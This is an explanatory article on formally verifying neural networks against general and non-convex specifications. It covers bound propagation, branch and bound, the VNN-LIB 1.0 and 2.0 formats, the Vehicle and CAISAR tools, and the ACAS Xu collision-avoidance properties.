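# Verifying Neural Networks Against Non-Convex and General Specifications

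## What does it mean to verify a specification, and what changes when it is not a ball?

Verifying a neural network means trying to prove that it behaves as required on every input in some region, or to find an input on which it does not. Testing can find a bad input but cannot prove that none exists, because the region contains far more inputs than anyone could test. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) point out in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* that even a search that follows the network's gradient towards a violation can stall before it reaches the worst input and make a violated property look satisfied.

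For a verifier, a trained network is a fixed function from one list of numbers to another. An image classifier, for example, takes in pixel brightnesses, outputs one score per label, and picks the label with the highest score. The network is made of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets, and applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation, to every resulting number. The usual activation in this literature is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each such unit is called a neuron, and its input z is called its pre-activation. The weights are constant after training, so the input is the only unknown. Everything in a ReLU network except the ReLUs is linear, so all the difficulty of verification comes from them.

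A specification, or property, consists of an input condition and an output condition. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) writes it as an implication: if x lies in a set X, then f(x) must lie in a set Y. A counterexample is an x in X whose output f(x) falls outside Y. Verifiers work on the negated specification, as a query about whether a counterexample exists. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), every specification file in this yearly competition of verifiers defines a counterexample, using a shared format called VNN-LIB. A result of "unsat" means that no such input exists, so the specification holds.

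Most published results concern a single kind of specification, local robustness. Take an image x0, let every pixel drift by at most ε, and demand that the label i* stay the same throughout:

- input condition: ‖x − x0‖∞ ≤ ε
- output condition: y_i* > y_j for every other label j

The L-infinity norm of a vector is the largest absolute value among its entries, so the input condition limits each pixel value separately to the range from x0,k − ε to x0,k + ε. This region is a cube, a special case of a box, although it is usually called a ball. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether verifiers can prove this kind of robustness for small image classifiers with 3,072 inputs and ε = 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale.

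Boxes are popular because it is easy to maximise a linear function over them. Each coordinate is set to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and its lower limit if it is negative. With 3,072 inputs, that takes 3,072 simple choices, even though the box has 2^3072 corners. The same procedure works when the sides have different lengths. For instance, the safeNLP benchmark starts from sentences that a language model has turned into points in 30-dimensional space, and uses the smallest box around all the rewordings of a sentence. That box is not a ball, but verification tools handle it in the same way. Difficulties arise when the region is not a box.

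### Three places where a specification can leave the pattern

The most obvious change is to the input region, which need not be a ball. *Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2027) checks a speed limit for a spacecraft approaching a dock. The permitted positions form an octagon with a small square cut out around the dock. The octagon has slanted sides, so any box around it includes corners where the spacecraft never is. The hole makes the region non-convex, because a line between two permitted points on opposite sides of the dock can pass through it. Another VNN-COMP benchmark, on the stability of a quadrotor controller, uses rings of the form c1 < V(x) < c2, where V is itself a trained function. Some definitions exclude even simpler regions. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) requires the input region to be connected, which excludes two separate boxes.

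The set of allowed outputs can also change. In the competition's Yolo benchmark for object detection, a property is verified if at least one predicted bounding box still finds the same object, with enough confidence, under every permitted disturbance of the image. This property joins conditions on several outputs with "or", whereas robustness joins them with "and".

Finally, the output condition may depend on the input. Qin and colleagues train a network to predict the next state of a damped pendulum from its current state. Friction removes energy from the pendulum, so the predicted state must not have more energy than the current one. The energy is mgh + ½ml²ω², where h is height, ω is angular velocity, l is length and m is mass. No fixed set Y can express the energy condition, because the allowed outputs depend on the current state. The relation can also be linear, as in the LinearizeNN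 benchmark, where the output of an aircraft-taxiing controller must stay within a fixed margin of a linear function of its input.

*PEREGRiNN* (2020) writes a specification as one formula that combines a polytope for the inputs, a polytope for the outputs, and a list of functions that constrain inputs and outputs jointly. Every piece has to be convex, which limits the specifications the formula can express.

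The borders between the three depend partly on how the problem is encoded. The LinearizeNN team could not state their relation directly in VNN-LIB 1.0, so they added a connection that carries the inputs straight through to the outputs, plus one more linear layer. This turned the relation into an ordinary output condition on a slightly larger network. *Beta-CROWN* (2021), which describes one of the core methods of the competition's winning tool, goes further and treats the whole output condition as a last layer, so that only f(x) > 0 is left to prove. Such encodings make many tools more general than they look, but they move the difficulty into the network. If the pendulum's energy is computed inside the network, for example, the network contains squares, which the verifier still has to bound.

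### The shape that matters is the shape of the search

Suppose a network has two outputs and the specification calls an output safe if y1 < 1 or y2 < 1. The safe set is non-convex because (0, 2) and (2, 0) are both safe but their midpoint, (1, 1), is not. A counterexample, however, must have y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≥ 1, and these inequalities define a quarter-plane, which is convex. The verifier searches the quarter-plane and never has to represent the safe set. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) observes that safe sets are likely to be non-convex and infers that checking them is computationally demanding, but that inference does not hold for the safe set above.

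Local robustness has a convex safe set, the intersection of the half-spaces y_i* > y_j. Its counterexamples are the outputs where some other label scores at least as high as i*, and with ten labels these form a union of nine half-spaces. The most studied property in the field is therefore, strictly speaking, a non-convex query. This causes little trouble because a verifier can split the query into only nine simple ones, one per rival label.

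Turning a specification into a query negates only the output condition, because a counterexample is an input x in the region X whose output f(x) lies outside the safe set Y. A convex notch cut out of Y therefore becomes a convex target for the search, which is easy to handle. A hole of the same shape in X is harder because it stays in the query and leaves the input region non-convex.

If the set of possible counterexamples is written as a union of convex pieces, each piece becomes a separate query. The property holds if every query returns "unsat" and fails if any returns a counterexample. As Liu and colleagues note, finitely many polytopes can approximate any closed and bounded set as closely as desired, so methods for polytopes extend to arbitrary shapes. However, this result does not limit how many polytopes are needed.

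### What a verifier's answer is worth

A verifier is sound if it never reports "proved" for a false property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it decides every query in its class. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) makes it part of soundness that reported counterexamples are genuine, whereas Liu and colleagues make it part of completeness. The difference matters little, because anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, which is much easier than checking a claimed proof.

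Both words describe an algorithm on paper, and its implementation can still give wrong answers because of rounding or bugs. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) note in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that networks run in finite-precision floating-point arithmetic, while solvers often treat them as functions of exact real numbers. A proof about the real-valued function can then miss a violation that rounding creates. As for bugs, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT that were incorrect or lacked their counterexample in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, where it placed fourth, and one from the winner, α,β-CROWN.

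### Linear bounds on a single neuron

How does a verifier prove anything about infinitely many inputs? The most successful approach replaces the network by linear functions that lie above and below it. One neuron is enough to show the idea:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), with x1 and x2 each between 0 and 1.

The pre-activation z = x1 + x2 − 1 has the range [l, u] = [−1, 1], with its minimum at (0, 0) and its maximum at (1, 1). A ReLU returns z when z is positive and zero when z is negative, so if the range were entirely positive or entirely negative, the neuron would be linear over the region and need no approximation. Here the range includes both negative and positive values, and researchers call such a neuron unstable.

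For an unstable neuron the verifier puts the bent graph of the ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u), which gives

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower line is y ≥ αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1; *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes it as a parameter that the verifier can optimise. This pair of lines is the ReLU relaxation. With l = −1 and u = 1 the upper line is (z + 1)/2, and substituting for z gives

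y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2.

The bound is linear in the inputs and holds everywhere on the square. We get a numerical bound by maximising it over the region, a step known as concretization. Both coefficients are positive, so the maximum occurs when both inputs are at their upper limits, which gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Hence y never exceeds 1. This limit is exact because the neuron outputs 1 at (1, 1). The linear bound is loose at other points, such as (0, 1), where it gives 1/2 but the true value of y is 0.

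Linear bound propagation applies the same substitution backwards through a deep network, layer by layer. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) starts with the output equal to itself, then replaces each layer's values with linear bounds in terms of the layer below until only the input x is left. At each ReLU, the sign of the coefficient determines whether the upper or the lower line applies. The verifier needs a range [l, u] for each hidden neuron before it can draw these lines, and it computes those ranges by running the same procedure with the hidden layer as the output. Each unstable neuron can add slack, which compounds with depth.

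A slanted or broken input region most directly affects concretization. Suppose the specification excluded the corner (1, 1). The inequality y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 and the conclusion y ≤ 1 would still hold, but a verifier that maximised over the enclosing square would take its bound from a point outside the specification, making the bound sound but possibly useless. Yarbrough and colleagues note that the tightest box around a slanted region can be arbitrarily larger than the region itself, so there is no general limit on how much precision a verifier can lose this way.

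### Branch and bound

A bound that is too loose to prove a property has not refuted it either. To get from "unknown" to an answer, verifiers divide the problem, because bounds get tighter on smaller pieces. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) recast verification as the search for a function's global minimum and found that several earlier methods, which had come out of logic solvers, were all instances of branch and bound. The loop has four steps:

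1. Bound: compute a linear bound for the current piece and concretize it.
2. Test: if the bound meets the property, the piece is proved. If not, run the real network at the point where the bound is worst. If the property fails there too, that point is a counterexample and the search is over.
3. Split: if the real network is fine at that point, the alarm was false. Cut the piece in two, either by halving the input box or by choosing an unstable ReLU and treating z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate cases.
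4. Repeat with both halves, until every piece is proved or one yields a counterexample.

Try it on the neuron from above, with the property that the output never exceeds the first input, y ≤ x1. The linear bound gives

y − x1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 − x1 = (x2 − x1)/2,

which reaches 1/2 at (0, 1). The property needs a value of at most 0, so this proves nothing. At (0, 1) the actual neuron outputs 0, and y − x1 is 0, which is allowed. The alarm was false, so split the ReLU. When z ≥ 0, y equals x1 + x2 − 1, so y − x1 = x2 − 1, which is never positive on the square. When z ≤ 0, y is 0 and y − x1 = −x1, which is never positive either. One split has proved the property.

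*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the property is, by contrast, false. A small network with two hidden layers takes inputs from the same unit square, and its output O must satisfy O + 2.5 ≥ 0. The first lower bound on O + 2.5 is −2.1, which is a false alarm, and both halves after the first split also raise false alarms. The next round of splitting produces four pieces. Two have lower bounds of 0.4 and are proved, one raises another false alarm at −0.3, and the last, at −1.4, contains a real counterexample. Because one counterexample is enough to disprove the property, the verifier can stop without settling the piece at −0.3.

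Ladner and colleagues report that linear bound propagation inside branch and bound, running on graphics processors, was again the best-performing approach in 2026. Its weakness is that a network with n ReLUs can require 2^n linear sub-problems in the worst case, as noted in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every instance. Even the small collision-avoidance networks used as a benchmark since 2017 have 300 ReLUs each. Much of the research therefore goes into choosing which neuron to split next.

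Splitting ReLUs eventually terminates. A network has finitely many neurons, and once the verifier has split all the unstable ones, each piece is linear and no relaxation error remains. Zhang and colleagues use this to show that their procedure is complete. Halving input boxes carries no such guarantee. Suppose the verifier tries to prove y ≤ x1 again by repeatedly cutting the square. Some box always touches the corner (0, 1), with width a and height b. On that box the ReLU is still unstable, and the upper bound on y − x1 is ab/(a + b). This bound shrinks with every cut but never reaches 0, so the loop runs forever even though the property is true. If the property is y ≤ x1 + 0.1 instead, the loop finishes after a few cuts. Input splitting works worst on properties that hold by a thin margin or none, and in practice a tool that relies on it sets a budget and answers "unknown" when the budget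 runs out.

*Fast and Complete* (2020) warns that branch and bound with ReLU splitting can be incomplete even when it covers every possible sub-problem with sound bounds. This can happen with the neuron when the property is y ≥ x1 + x2 − 1, which is true by the definition of ReLU. In the case z ≤ 0, y is 0, so the verifier must show that x1 + x2 − 1 is at most 0. Over the whole square this expression reaches 1, at (1, 1), so a bound computed there cannot prove the property, and no ReLU is left to split. (A lower line with α = 1 would have proved this property before any split, but a deep network may have no such choice.) The condition z ≤ 0 means x1 + x2 ≤ 1, which excludes (1, 1) and cuts the square down to a triangle. Even a verifier that began with a box therefore has a region with a slanted face after a single split, and it has to use that face when it computes the bound. Beta-CROWN does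 so by building the split conditions into the bound propagation.

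## How is a general specification written down?

A verifier reads two files, one with the trained network and one with the query. The network is stored in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), an open format that represents a network as a graph of operations, so that a model trained in one framework can run in another. The query is written in VNN-LIB, which borrows its notation from SMT-LIB, the common language of general-purpose logic solvers. A tool that relies on VNN-LIB cannot check a property that the format cannot express, unless someone can build the missing part into the network.

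### VNN-LIB 1.0

Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, use a network that imitates a car's adaptive cruise control. It has three inputs: the car's own speed (0 to 50), the relative speed of the car ahead (−50 to 50) and the distance between the two (0 to 150). Its one output is an acceleration, which must stay between −3 and 1. In VNN-LIB 1.0, names beginning with X stand for inputs and names beginning with Y for outputs. Since competition files describe counterexamples, the output condition appears in negated form:

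```
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 50.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -50.0))
(assert (<= X_1 50.0))
(assert (>= X_2 0.0))
(assert (<= X_2 150.0))
(assert (or (< Y_0 -3.0) (> Y_0 1.0)))
```

Operators come before their arguments, so `(<= X_0 50.0)` means X_0 ≤ 50. All the assertions must hold at once. The verifier looks for three input values in these ranges for which the network's output Y_0 is too low or too high.

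The input condition can contain "or" too. According to Ladner and colleagues, competition specifications take the form of an "or" over "and" on both sides, meaning a list of cases, each of which is a list of constraints that must hold together. This is enough for some non-convex regions. Given a box with two inputs, one more line cuts a square hole out of its middle:

```
(assert (or (<= X_0 -1.0) (>= X_0 1.0) (<= X_1 -1.0) (>= X_1 1.0)))
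```

A point satisfies this line if it lies on or beyond at least one side of the hole.

A 1.0 file can refer to only one network, with one input and one output, each a tensor (an array of numbers with any number of dimensions). To compare two runs, users had to merge two copies of the network into one large ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that the solver cannot detect that the copies are identical, so it cannot reuse bounds from one for the other. They also object that the merged file it verifies is not the file that anyone deploys.

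### Why version 1.0 needed replacing

Roy and colleagues list four defects: limited expressive power, no formal syntax, no type system and no semantics. A semantics would be a fixed rule for deriving the mathematical problem from the file.

Because VNN-LIB had no formal syntax, solvers came to accept incompatible variants of it, and researchers still describe it differently. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) state in *The CAISAR Platform* that it allows only linear constraints joined by "and". Demarchi and colleagues describe it as allowing "or" between several safe output regions. Ladner and colleagues report that it allows "or" for both inputs and outputs, but say that version 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic constraints.

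The missing semantics is more serious. Demarchi and colleagues describe the output part of a specification as the safe zone, whereas in the competition it describes the violation. If someone writes a file under one convention and a tool reads it under the other, the tool solves the wrong problem without warning. ONNX has a similar weakness. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) found that the ONNX documentation defines the convolution operator, a standard building block of image networks, in one sentence with no formula.

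Cordeiro and colleagues also complain about length. Robustness around a single image takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB, because every pixel needs its own bounds. Whoever writes the file must also negate the property by hand. Mistakes are easy to make even in tiny specifications. In the cruise-control paper, the formula limits the acceleration to between −3 and 1, but the sentence explaining it gives −1 to 3.

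### VNN-LIB 2.0

Version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard came out in December 2025. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) also announced ready-made parsers, which ran 2 to 1,000 times faster than those in some existing solvers. A 2.0 file states the version number, declares one or more networks, and then lists assertions.

The following query (without its version line) concerns a property that version 1.0 could not state directly. The property is that if two traffic situations differ only in the distance to the car ahead, the cruise control should accelerate at least as much in the one with the larger gap.

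```
(declare-network near
  (declare-input X real [3])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network far
  (equal-to near)
  (declare-input V real [3])
  (declare-output W real [1]))

(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 50.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -50.0) (<= X[1] 50.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[2] 0.0) (<= V[2] 150.0)))
(assert (and (== V[0] X[0]) (== V[1] X[1])))
(assert (> V[2] X[2]))
(assert (< W[0] Y[0]))
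```

The `equal-to` line means that both declarations refer to the same ONNX file, so the solver can reuse results about one copy for the other. The `isomorphic-to` line is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

Declaring more than one network can also help describe an input region. The quadrotor benchmark uses rings of the form c1 < V(x) < c2, where V is a trained function. To describe a ring, a user can declare V as a second network, set its input equal to the controller's, and require its output to lie between c1 and c2.

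A single network may have several inputs, such as an image and some data about it, and several outputs. A declaration can also name a hidden layer, so that assertions can constrain intermediate values. The query has to identify hidden layers by their ONNX names. Roy and colleagues keep other declarations independent of the names in the ONNX file, so that a query still works after someone exports the model again.

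Every variable has a numeric type, such as float32 or int32, and both sides of a comparison must have the same type. This is awkward for quantisation, which stores a network in coarser numbers such as 8-bit integers. Roy and colleagues mention comparing a network with its quantised version as a use for `isomorphic-to`, which accepts networks of different types, but the typing rules don't allow a float32 output to be compared directly with an 8-bit integer one. The specification's author can avoid the problem by declaring everything as `real`, as in the query above, which lets the solver ignore rounding.

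ONNX has no formal semantics and keeps changing. Roy and colleagues therefore list what any network format must supply, including its numeric types and the function that each model computes, and define VNN-LIB's semantics relative to that list. A new ONNX release then requires new entries in the list but no new version of VNN-LIB. They also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant, or program that checks formal proofs, to rule out internal contradictions.

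### What the grammar leaves out

Assertions in 2.0 can use "and", "or", six comparisons (<, ≤, >, ≥, =, ≠), addition, subtraction and multiplication. There is no "not", no "if" and no division, but an author can often rewrite a condition to avoid them:

| Wanted | Equivalent in VNN-LIB 2.0 |
|---|---|
| not (a ≤ b) | a > b |
| if a ≤ b then c ≤ d | a > b or c ≤ d |
| absolute value of a at most c | a ≤ c and a ≥ −c |
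| maximum of a and b at least c | a ≥ c or b ≥ c |
| a/b ≤ c, where b is positive | a ≤ c × b |
| Euclidean distance at most r | sum of squared differences ≤ r × r |
| sine, cosine or exponential of a | none |

VNN-LIB 2.0 allows variables to be multiplied together, so it can express polynomial conditions. The condition on the pendulum's energy is polynomial if the network's inputs and outputs include the pendulum's height. If they include its angle instead, the height depends on a cosine, which the specification's author has to compute inside the network. Alberti and colleagues count 193 operators in ONNX, so the network file can express far more than the query file. However, the verifier must be able to bound any operators the author adds. Verifiers also need not support the whole VNN-LIB grammar. The standard defines subsets of the language and a command that lets a tool report what it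 accepts.

The restriction on quantifiers is harder to get around. A 2.0 query always means "there exists an input for which all the assertions hold". This covers two kinds of property:

- "For every input, the acceleration stays in range." The author negates it, and "unsat" proves it.
- "Some input makes the car brake at −3." The author writes it as it stands, and "sat" proves it.

Some properties mix "for every" and "there exists". An example is that for every acceleration between −3 and 1, there is a traffic situation in which the network produces it. The negation is that there is an acceleration a in this range such that f(x) ≠ a for every input x. The grammar cannot express this because "for every input" still appears, now inside a "there exists", and negating again only restores the original property. Such properties are also harder to decide, so a richer grammar alone would not make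 them checkable.

Derivatives of the network are missing as well, although Roy and colleagues have received a proposal to add them.

### The embedding gap

Even when VNN-LIB can express a property, the file may be hard to relate to the real problem. For example, Alberti and colleagues quote the first property of the collision-avoidance benchmark, ACAS Xu, in the original units. It says that if the intruder is at least 55,947.691 away, the own aircraft's speed is at least 1,145 and the intruder's is at most 60, then the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below 1,500. The network's designers rescaled each score by subtracting about 7.519 and dividing by about 373.95, so the limit that a verifier checks is roughly 3.991. An aviation engineer can judge whether 1,500 is a sensible limit but not 3.991, and the query file does not record the conversion.

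Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, call this kind of problem the embedding gap. In their account, a program first embeds a real situation as a vector, then runs the network, then translates the output back into real quantities. Proving the whole program safe takes three steps:

1. Prove that the program is safe if its controller has some property Φ, stated in real units.
2. Prove that any network with a property Ξ, stated about vectors, gives a controller with property Φ.
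3. Prove that the actual network has property Ξ.

Proof assistants handle the first step and neural network verifiers handle the third, but neither suits the second. Verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary embedding code, and in a proof assistant the user would have to write out Ξ by hand, possibly with tens of thousands of inputs.

An embedding can also change the shape of the input region. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes/no input that the program encodes as 0 or 1. The exact input condition, x = 0 or x = 1, describes a non-convex region of two separate points. Each such "or" greatly increases the computation needed for verification, and twenty yes/no inputs give about a million combinations. Most people therefore write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead. A proof over that interval still covers both real cases, but a counterexample may occur at a value such as x = 0.97, which the real input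 never takes.

Datasets cause a similar difficulty. A specification should cover the inputs the network will receive in use, but nobody can define that set exactly, so authors usually approximate it by a small region around every training example. The result is a union of thousands to hundreds of millions of regions, far too many to write into a query file.

### Vehicle: one property, many queries

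Vehicle is a specification language with a compiler, built to automate the second step. Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate it on a simulated car on a straight road 6 units wide, with a shifting crosswind and a position sensor that can be off by 0.25. The network receives the current sensor reading x and the previous reading p, and outputs a change in sideways velocity. In Agda they proved that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind never shifts by more than 1 per time step and the controller meets this condition:

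if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |p| ≤ 3.25, then |controller(x, p) + 2x − p| < 1.25.

The 3.25 is the sensor error plus half the width of the road. The program rescales each of the readings x and p to (reading + 4)/8 before passing it to the network, and the user writes this formula into the Vehicle specification next to the safety condition.

The compiler then eliminates the real-world variables. With x0 and x1 for the two rescaled readings, x = 8x0 − 4 and p = 8x1 − 4, so 2x − p becomes 16x0 − 8x1 − 4. The limits of ±3.25 turn into 0.09375 and 0.90625. A counterexample can break the output condition in two ways, by being too high or too low, which gives two queries about the network's output y0:

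- y0 + 16x0 − 8x1 ≥ 5.25
- y0 + 16x0 − 8x1 ≤ 2.75

Vehicle passes both queries to Marabou, a verifier based on constraint solving. If both are unsatisfiable, the condition holds. If Marabou finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back to the original units.

Vehicle compiles a longer specification into a tree of "and" and "or" nodes with a query at each leaf, then combines the answers from the leaves upwards. According to Vehicle's manual page *Verifying a specification*, an "and" inside a "for every", an "or" inside a "there exists", and any "if" tend to multiply the number of queries. The user can also attach a whole dataset by name, so a robustness specification for thousands of images stays short even though it produces a very large number of queries.

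An error in a compiler of this kind could also invalidate a proof. Daggitt and colleagues addressed this by proving in Agda that the translation into queries is sound, but they did not verify the part that exports finished results to a proof assistant.

Vehicle makes specifications easier to write but does not enlarge the set of properties that Marabou can check. Vehicle rejects nonlinear conditions such as x × x > 2, which the grammar of VNN-LIB 2.0 accepts. It also rejects any property that nests "for every" and "there exists", even implicitly. The manual's example contains two "for every"s with a "not" between them, which is logically the same as a "for every" followed by a "there exists". Vehicle accepts properties that are combined without nesting, such as "for every x, A" and "for some y, B", because it can check them separately.

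### CAISAR: moving the specification into the network

Alberti and colleagues' CAISAR platform connects one specification language to nine verification tools. Unlike Vehicle, which rewrites the property to fit the network, CAISAR extends the network by translating arithmetic in the specification into ONNX operators and attaching them. It can combine several networks into one in the same way. The tools then receive an ordinary query about a larger network.

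Alberti and colleagues measured the effect of building the rescaling into the network by checking ten ACAS Xu properties twice, once with the usual rescaled numbers and once in original units with the extended network. PyRAT, which later placed third in VNN-COMP 2026, proved six of the ten in the first form but only two in the second, and ran out of time on the rest. Apart from three crashes, nnenum gave consistent answers at almost the same speed. Marabou could not read the extended networks. Its Python version could, but it reported counterexamples to three true properties.

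In principle, the rescaling should add almost no overhead, because it is linear and could be absorbed into the weights of the network's first and last layers. Alberti and colleagues attribute the actual overhead to CAISAR adding the rescaling as many separate operations on single numbers, whereas verifiers work best on large arrays.

They also tested two properties of pairs of networks. In the first, one network feeds its output into another, and the final label must stay the same when the input changes. PyRAT and nnenum timed out after an hour, and Marabou's Python version failed to prove the property. The second property requires two networks to agree to within 0.125 on every input in a five-dimensional box, and every tool timed out on it.

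## How do verifiers handle "and" and "or" in the output condition?

Negating a specification swaps "and" with "or", so the "and" over rival labels in local robustness becomes an "or" in the query. The connective in the query determines what the verifier has to prove.

An "or" in the query lists several ways for an output to be unsafe. The verifier has to rule out all of them, but it can take them one at a time and use a different argument for each. An "and" describes a single way of being unsafe that requires several conditions to hold at once, so ruling out any one of them is enough. This is difficult when each condition is possible by itself and only the combination is impossible.

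### An "and" that no single bound can refute

Suppose a network has one input t between 0 and 1 and two outputs, y1 = 2t and y2 = 2(1 − t), and an output is unsafe if y1 and y2 are both at least 1.2. No value of t meets both conditions, so the network is safe. A verifier that bounds each output separately can't prove this, because y1 reaches 2 at t = 1 and y2 reaches 2 at t = 0, so each condition is possible on its own.

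One remedy is to add the two conditions together. If both outputs were at least 1.2, their sum would be at least 2.4, but the sum is always 2. Another is to split the input range at t = 0.5. On the left half y1 is at most 1, and on the right half y2 is at most 1, so one condition fails on each half.

The sum can also have unequal weights. If both outputs are at least 1.2, so is every weighted average λy1 + (1 − λ)y2. The largest value of this average is 2λ or 2(1 − λ), whichever is greater, so it stays below 1.2 only if λ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The verifier therefore has to find suitable weights, and sometimes there are none. Suppose y1 = max(0, 4t − 2), y2 = max(0, 2 − 4t), and an output is unsafe if both are at least 0.8. One of the two is always 0, so the property holds. However, the outputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both possible, so every weighted average reaches at least 1 somewhere,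 and the verifier has to split.

The first network also shows that plain branch and bound can be incomplete. The network has no ReLUs, so a verifier that splits only ReLUs and bounds each output separately has nothing to split and must return "unknown". To be complete, the verifier has to check the conditions together at the end. It can do this with a linear program, which has only linear constraints and which standard solvers can decide.

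### Two collision-avoidance properties

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defined ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks that the yearly competition still uses. Each network receives the distance ρ to the intruder in feet, the angle θ to the intruder, the intruder's relative heading ψ, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (COC), weak left (WL), weak right (WR), strong left (SL) and strong right (SR). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

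Property 3 concerns an intruder directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The network must not advise "clear of conflict", so some other advisory must have a lower score. That is an "or" in the specification and an "and" in the query. A counterexample satisfies:

- 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980, intruder speed ≥ 960
- COC ≤ WL and COC ≤ WR and COC ≤ SL and COC ≤ SR

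Property 5 concerns a nearby intruder approaching from the left. The network must advise "strong right", and a counterexample satisfies:

- 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400, 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4, −3.141592 ≤ ψ ≤ −3.136592, own speed from 100 to 400, intruder speed from 0 to 400
- COC < SR or WL < SR or WR < SR or SL < SR

A verifier can treat property 5 as four separate searches. It can prove property 3 with a single comparison if one advisory, such as "strong left", beats "clear of conflict" throughout the region. If no single advisory does, for example because "strong left" beats it in one part of the region and "strong right" in another, the verifier has to split the region or combine the conditions.

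Two other properties mix the connectives. The last column shows what Katz and colleagues found with their solver, also called Reluplex.

| Property | Requirement | Output condition of the query | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | COC never has the lowest score | "and" of four comparisons | held on all 42 networks tested, about 11 minutes each on average |
| 5 | SR has the lowest score | "or" of four comparisons | held on one network, 5.4 hours |
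| 7 | neither SL nor SR ever has the lowest score | "or" of two "and"s | timed out |
| 8 | WL or COC has the lowest score | "and" of two "or"s | counterexample after 11 hours |

The times do not show how much "and" and "or" alone affect verification time, because the properties also differ in their networks and input regions. Katz and colleagues attribute the timeout to property 7's large input region and to the particular network.

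### Expanding the query into cases

Any mixture of "and" and "or" can be rewritten as an "or" of "and"s, called disjunctive normal form, and the verifier can then check each "and" as a separate query. If the verifier is complete for the separate queries, it is complete for the whole condition. Competition files already have this form, so whoever writes them has to do any expansion beforehand.

Splitting the output condition into cases can require many queries. Property 5 gives four and property 7 gives two. Property 8 gives sixteen, because each case takes one comparison from the first "or" and one from the second. In general, an "and" of k "or"s with m alternatives each expands into m^k cases. With two alternatives, ten "or"s give 1,024 cases, twenty give about a million and thirty give about a billion. An "or" in the input condition multiplies the count further.

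A person can sometimes find a split with fewer cases than the mechanical rule produces. A counterexample to property 8 is an input on which neither WL nor COC has the lowest score, so one of the other three advisories must have a lower score than both. This gives three cases of two comparisons each, instead of sixteen cases.

The competition's Yolo benchmark shows how quickly the expansion gets out of hand. According to Ladner and colleagues, the network divides an image into a 13 × 13 grid and predicts five bounding boxes for each cell, which makes 845 boxes. The requirement that at least one box still finds the object, whatever the disturbance, looks like a "there exists" inside a "for every", which VNN-LIB cannot express, but the list of boxes is finite, so it is only a long "or":

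box 1 succeeds or box 2 succeeds or … or box 845 succeeds.

In a counterexample, all 845 boxes fail. If success depended only on confidence, the verifier could check this with a single query that joins 845 comparisons with "and". But a box can fail because its confidence is too low or because its predicted class is wrong. With just these two ways to fail, expanding the condition over all the boxes gives 2^845 cases. A proof may still be easy if one box succeeds under every disturbance, since the verifier can then ignore the other 844. It is harder when different boxes succeed under different disturbances.

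### Folding the condition into the network

Another approach is to extend the network until it has a single output that shows whether the condition holds. Write each condition as a quantity that is at least 0 when the condition is true, such as y1 − 1.2. An "and" is true exactly when the smallest of these quantities is at least 0, and an "or" when the largest is. Extra min and max layers, nested in the same way as the formula, turn any such combination into one number m, and the query becomes m ≥ 0. In a ReLU network these layers need no new kind of operation:

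- min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)
- max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)

Combining n quantities takes n − 1 extra ReLUs. With the two ways to fail described above and a single comparison for the object's label, the Yolo property needs 845 ReLUs for the boxes and 844 to combine them, so 1,689 neurons replace the formula's 2^845 cases. The identities are exact, so a verifier that is complete for ReLU networks remains complete. The worst case is still exponential, because the verifier may have to split the new ReLUs.

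In the example with y1 = 2t and y2 = 2(1 − t), folding the "and" gives

m = y1 − 1.2 − ReLU(y1 − y2).

To bound m from above, the verifier replaces the ReLU by its adjustable lower line, α(y1 − y2). This gives

m ≤ (1 − α)y1 + αy2 − 1.2,

which is the weighted average again. With α = 0.5 the right-hand side is −0.2 for every t, so m is never at least 0 and the property is proved. A verifier that optimises α therefore looks for good weights without any special code for "and". A verifier that tries only α = 0 and α = 1 gets a bound of 0.8 both times and has to split the new ReLU. That split separates y1 ≥ y2 from y1 ≤ y2, which cuts the input range at t = 0.5.

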